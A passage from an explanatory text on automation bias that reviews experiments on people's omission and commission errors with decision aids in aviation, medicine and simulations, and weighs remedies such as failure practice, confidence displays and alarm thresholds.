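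Mosier (2001) studied the question with flight crews in *Aircrews and automation bias*. Skitka reports that in a companion study with pilots at NASA's Ames Research Center, presumably the same one, automation bias remained a problem for two-person crews. That study had no pilots flying alone, so it shows that crews make these errors but not whether a second pilot reduces them.

The crew experiments provide little evidence about whether the two errors share a cause, because a remedy that leaves both errors unchanged may have failed to affect any of their causes.

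### Practice with an aid that fails

Bahner and colleagues compared warning people that an aid can fail with also letting them see it fail. They used AutoCAMS, the life-support simulation, with 23 engineering students. All the students heard that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. During an hour of training, the aid detected all ten faults for some students (the *information group*) and missed two of the ten for the others (the *practice group*). Students in the practice group recorded every fault they noticed, and the experimenter then told them how they had done, so they knew what the aid had missed.

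Everyone then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It detected and diagnosed nine faults correctly, then missed the tenth. On that fault, 80 percent of the information group made an omission error, compared with 18 percent of the practice group. In the two minutes before each of the nine earlier faults, when no alarm was on, the practice group had also opened more readings, about 19 a minute compared with about 14 for the information group.

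Practice with missed alarms didn't change how students treated the aid's advice. Before ordering a repair, both groups opened about 60 percent of the readings needed to confirm each of the first nine diagnoses. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, 74 percent of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups.

The result for checking is more informative than the result for errors. By the time the aid gave the wrong diagnosis, it had missed two faults for everyone, so the information group had also experienced missed alarms. The first nine diagnoses came before either of those misses, when only the practice group had seen the aid fail. Still, the high commission rate across both groups suggests that experiencing missed alarms, in training or at work, gives people little protection against wrong advice.

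When the aid missed another fault, 22 percent of the information group and 18 percent of the practice group made an omission error. The information group had apparently learned about as much from a single missed alarm during the session as the practice group had from training. The main benefit of practice may therefore be that people first see the aid fail in training, where the failure harms nobody.

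Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by the same research group, in which some students practised with an aid that gave wrong diagnoses. These students later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only heard that failures might occur. But they didn't look at more readings while the aid was silent, though this finding came from an exploratory analysis and Bahner and colleagues are cautious about it. In the later AutoCAMS experiment, students who had met an early wrong diagnosis were less likely to follow another, which suggests that this kind of practice reduces commission errors as well as increasing checking.

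The two experiments together are much better evidence than either alone that people learn to doubt an aid's alarms and its advice separately. The first result alone could mean that practice with missed alarms slightly increases all kinds of checking, with only the effect during silence large enough to measure. But then practice with wrong diagnoses should also have had its clearest effect during silence, and the effect appeared in the checking of diagnoses instead. The experiments don't show that the learning process differs between the two, since the same process could teach people to doubt whichever function has failed.

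Bahner and colleagues also tested whether the same people made both errors, which the totals from the flying and prescribing experiments couldn't show. Students who made one error were no more likely to make the other. The researchers also found no link between how much students looked around while the aid was silent and how thoroughly they checked its diagnoses. These results count against a shared disposition to both errors, and the researchers conclude that the two are independent.

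A sample of 23 students is too small to support that conclusion. Even if 9 of 15 students who followed the wrong diagnosis (60 percent) had missed the first unannounced fault, compared with 1 of 6 who rejected it (17 percent), the difference wouldn't have been statistically significant. Practice, rather than disposition, had also made omission errors rare in half of the sample, which would make a correlation harder to see.

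Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include practice with failures of every function people will use, and this is the safer inference. A pharmacist who has seen prescribing software fail to flag a dangerous drug combination may still accept its next wrong recommendation.

### Confidence displays and plain information

An aid that is right 90 percent of the time is usually more likely to be wrong in some cases than in others. If it shows an estimate of how likely it is to be right in each case, people can focus their checking where it is most useful.

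In 2006, McGuirl and Sarter had 30 instructor pilots fly simulated approaches with an aid for detecting and handling ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other half saw a continually updated display of its confidence, and they had fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. But a stall can result from following wrong advice or from missing a problem, so a count of stalls doesn't separate the two errors.

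A confidence display is best suited to commission errors, because the number appears next to the advice the person is about to follow. It can reduce omission errors only if the aid also shows its confidence when it has raised no alarm. In the 1,000-case example, the aid at its strict setting raises no alarm in 946 cases, 15 of which have a problem. Suppose it has low confidence in 46 of those 946 cases, which contain 10 of the 15 problems.

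If preventing a miss is worth the effort of 100 checks, the user should check the 46 unsure cases, because those 46 checks would prevent 10 misses, a benefit worth 1,000 checks. Checking the other 900 cases would prevent only 5 misses, a benefit worth 500 checks, so it isn't worth the effort. Without the display, the user can't tell the two groups apart and has to treat all 946 cases alike. However, the display works here as a second, weaker alarm, and 36 of its 46 signals are false.

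Ibrahim and colleagues report that signs of certainty affect how much people over-rely on AI, but that current language models can't reliably express uncertainty. A fluent answer can sound confident when it is wrong. They also describe explanations that adapt to the model's confidence, for example by presenting alternative answers when confidence is low. Such explanations could help people notice wrong advice, but they don't alert anyone to a problem missing from the model's answer.

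Designers can also have an aid describe a situation without telling people what to do. In their 2001 experiment on icing, Sarter and Schroeder compared a display that showed where the ice was with one that told pilots how to respond. When the aid was wrong, pilots performed worse than they did without it, especially when it gave commands. A pilot who reads "ice on the tail" still has to choose a response, and so has a chance to notice that the aircraft isn't behaving as it should.

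The AutoCAMS comparison of three versions of the aid showed no similar benefit, but every version named the fault, so none left the diagnosis to the student. Removing the commands also does not reduce omission errors if people still wait for the aid to alert them.

### Judging before seeing the advice

A doctor who has to record a diagnosis before seeing an AI's suggestion can't use the suggestion as a reason to skip examining the patient. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this arrangement in 2021, along with versions in which people had to wait for the suggestion or ask for it. Taken together, people in these arrangements followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw the suggestion immediately with an explanation. The experiment measured responses to wrong advice, so it tested only commission errors.

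More recent experiments on AI advice have the same limitation. In the 2026 pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, every expert had made an unaided estimate two weeks before seeing the AI's, yet some abandoned correct judgements. There was no comparison group that skipped the first estimate, so we can't tell whether making one helped. The experts could also have forgotten their estimates after two weeks, whereas a doctor who sees the AI's diagnosis a minute after recording their own is unlikely to forget it.

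In their 2026 experiments with language models, Liu and Gao demanded checking more directly. One model refuted most false assurances when they asked it to check each claim separately. This result covers only commission errors, so it doesn't show how to make a model, or a person, look for problems that nobody has mentioned.

In principle, making a judgement before seeing the aid's output should also reduce omissions. A mammogram reader who has to decide before the marks appear can't use the absence of marks as a reason to skip parts of the image. But Alberdi and colleagues warn that this remedy may fail or even make omissions worse.

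One reason is that recording a first decision takes time. In the earlier example, a reader with 60 seconds for each patient had 40 left after dealing with the marks. If this step takes 10 seconds, only 30 remain. Readers who were already searching the whole image gain nothing from it.

The other reason is that the remedy may address the wrong cause. Readers who demand stronger evidence when there is no mark can record "no recall" as their first decision and wait to see whether a mark changes their mind. That first decision would look independent, even though the reader made it with the software in mind. A hospital could test for this by comparing the first decisions of readers who know they will see marks later with those of readers who know they won't.

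The mammography software's rule against cancelling a recall after seeing the marks has the same weakness. It protects patients the reader had already decided to recall, but not those the reader would have recalled without the software.

### Moving the alarm threshold

Designers can also set an aid to raise an alarm on weaker evidence, as in the move from the strict to the lenient setting in the 1,000-case example. The aid then misses fewer problems but gives more false alarms. If people's behaviour stayed the same, they would make fewer omission errors and more commission errors.

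But at the lenient setting, people are likely to comply less with alarms and rely more on silence. The next table shows what could happen, using the numbers of problems and alarms from the earlier example and invented user responses.

| | Strict setting | Lenient setting |
|---|---|---|
| Problems the aid misses | 15 | 5 |
| Problems the user finds anyway | 6 | 0 |
| **Omission errors** | **9** | **5** |
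| Correct alarms the user dismisses | 2 of 35 | 9 of 45 |
| **All problems missed** | **11** | **14** |
| **Commission errors (false alarms followed)** | **10 of 19** | **19 of 95** |

At the lenient setting, this user makes fewer omission errors but misses more problems in total, because the frequent false alarms lead them to dismiss more correct ones. They are also less likely to follow any given false alarm, but they follow more false alarms overall. The lenient setting could result in fewer missed problems if users responded differently. For example, a user who dismissed only 4 of the 45 correct alarms would miss 9 problems instead of 11.

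Alberdi and colleagues add that an aid might reduce misses in a common type of case but increase them in a rare and difficult one. The average patient would then be safer, while patients of a certain age or ethnic group would be at greater risk. Because designers can't easily predict these effects, Alberdi and colleagues suggest making the aid and the procedure for using it adjustable, so that people can correct the balance once the aid is in use.

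Changing the aid's threshold is a poor way to test whether the two errors share a cause, even if one error rises while the other falls. The change affects how often people have the chance to make each error, as well as how they respond. Someone with a single tendency to follow the aid would show the same trade-off.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

Reducing these errors therefore requires knowing which cause is producing them. The evidence in the table below is strongest for accountability and for practice with failures, though it comes mostly from studies of students. Two of the remedies are conjectures, and the effects of the others on the opposite error are mostly inferred from how those remedies work.

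| Cause | Error it produces | Remedy that reaches it | Likely effect on the other error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving responsibility to the aid | Both | Accountability for accuracy | Reduces both |
| Not searching while the aid is silent | Omission | Practice with missed alarms | Little or none |
| Not checking advice | Commission | Practice with wrong advice, or an explanation of both errors | Little or none from practice; unclear for an explanation |
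| Checking advice without registering what the evidence shows | Commission | Reporting the key evidence before accepting the advice (conjecture) | None, or more omissions if it takes time from searching |
| Giving the aid's output too much weight | Commission, or omission if the person dismisses a problem because there was no alarm | A display of the aid's confidence in each case | Reduces omissions only if the display also covers silence |
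| Demanding stronger evidence when there is no alarm | Omission | A standard for acting that stays the same with or without the aid (conjecture) | Little, though people may act needlessly more often |
| Running short of time because of alarms | Omission | More time for each case, or a higher alarm threshold | More time may also reduce commissions; a higher threshold gives fewer false alarms, but people may follow a larger share of them |
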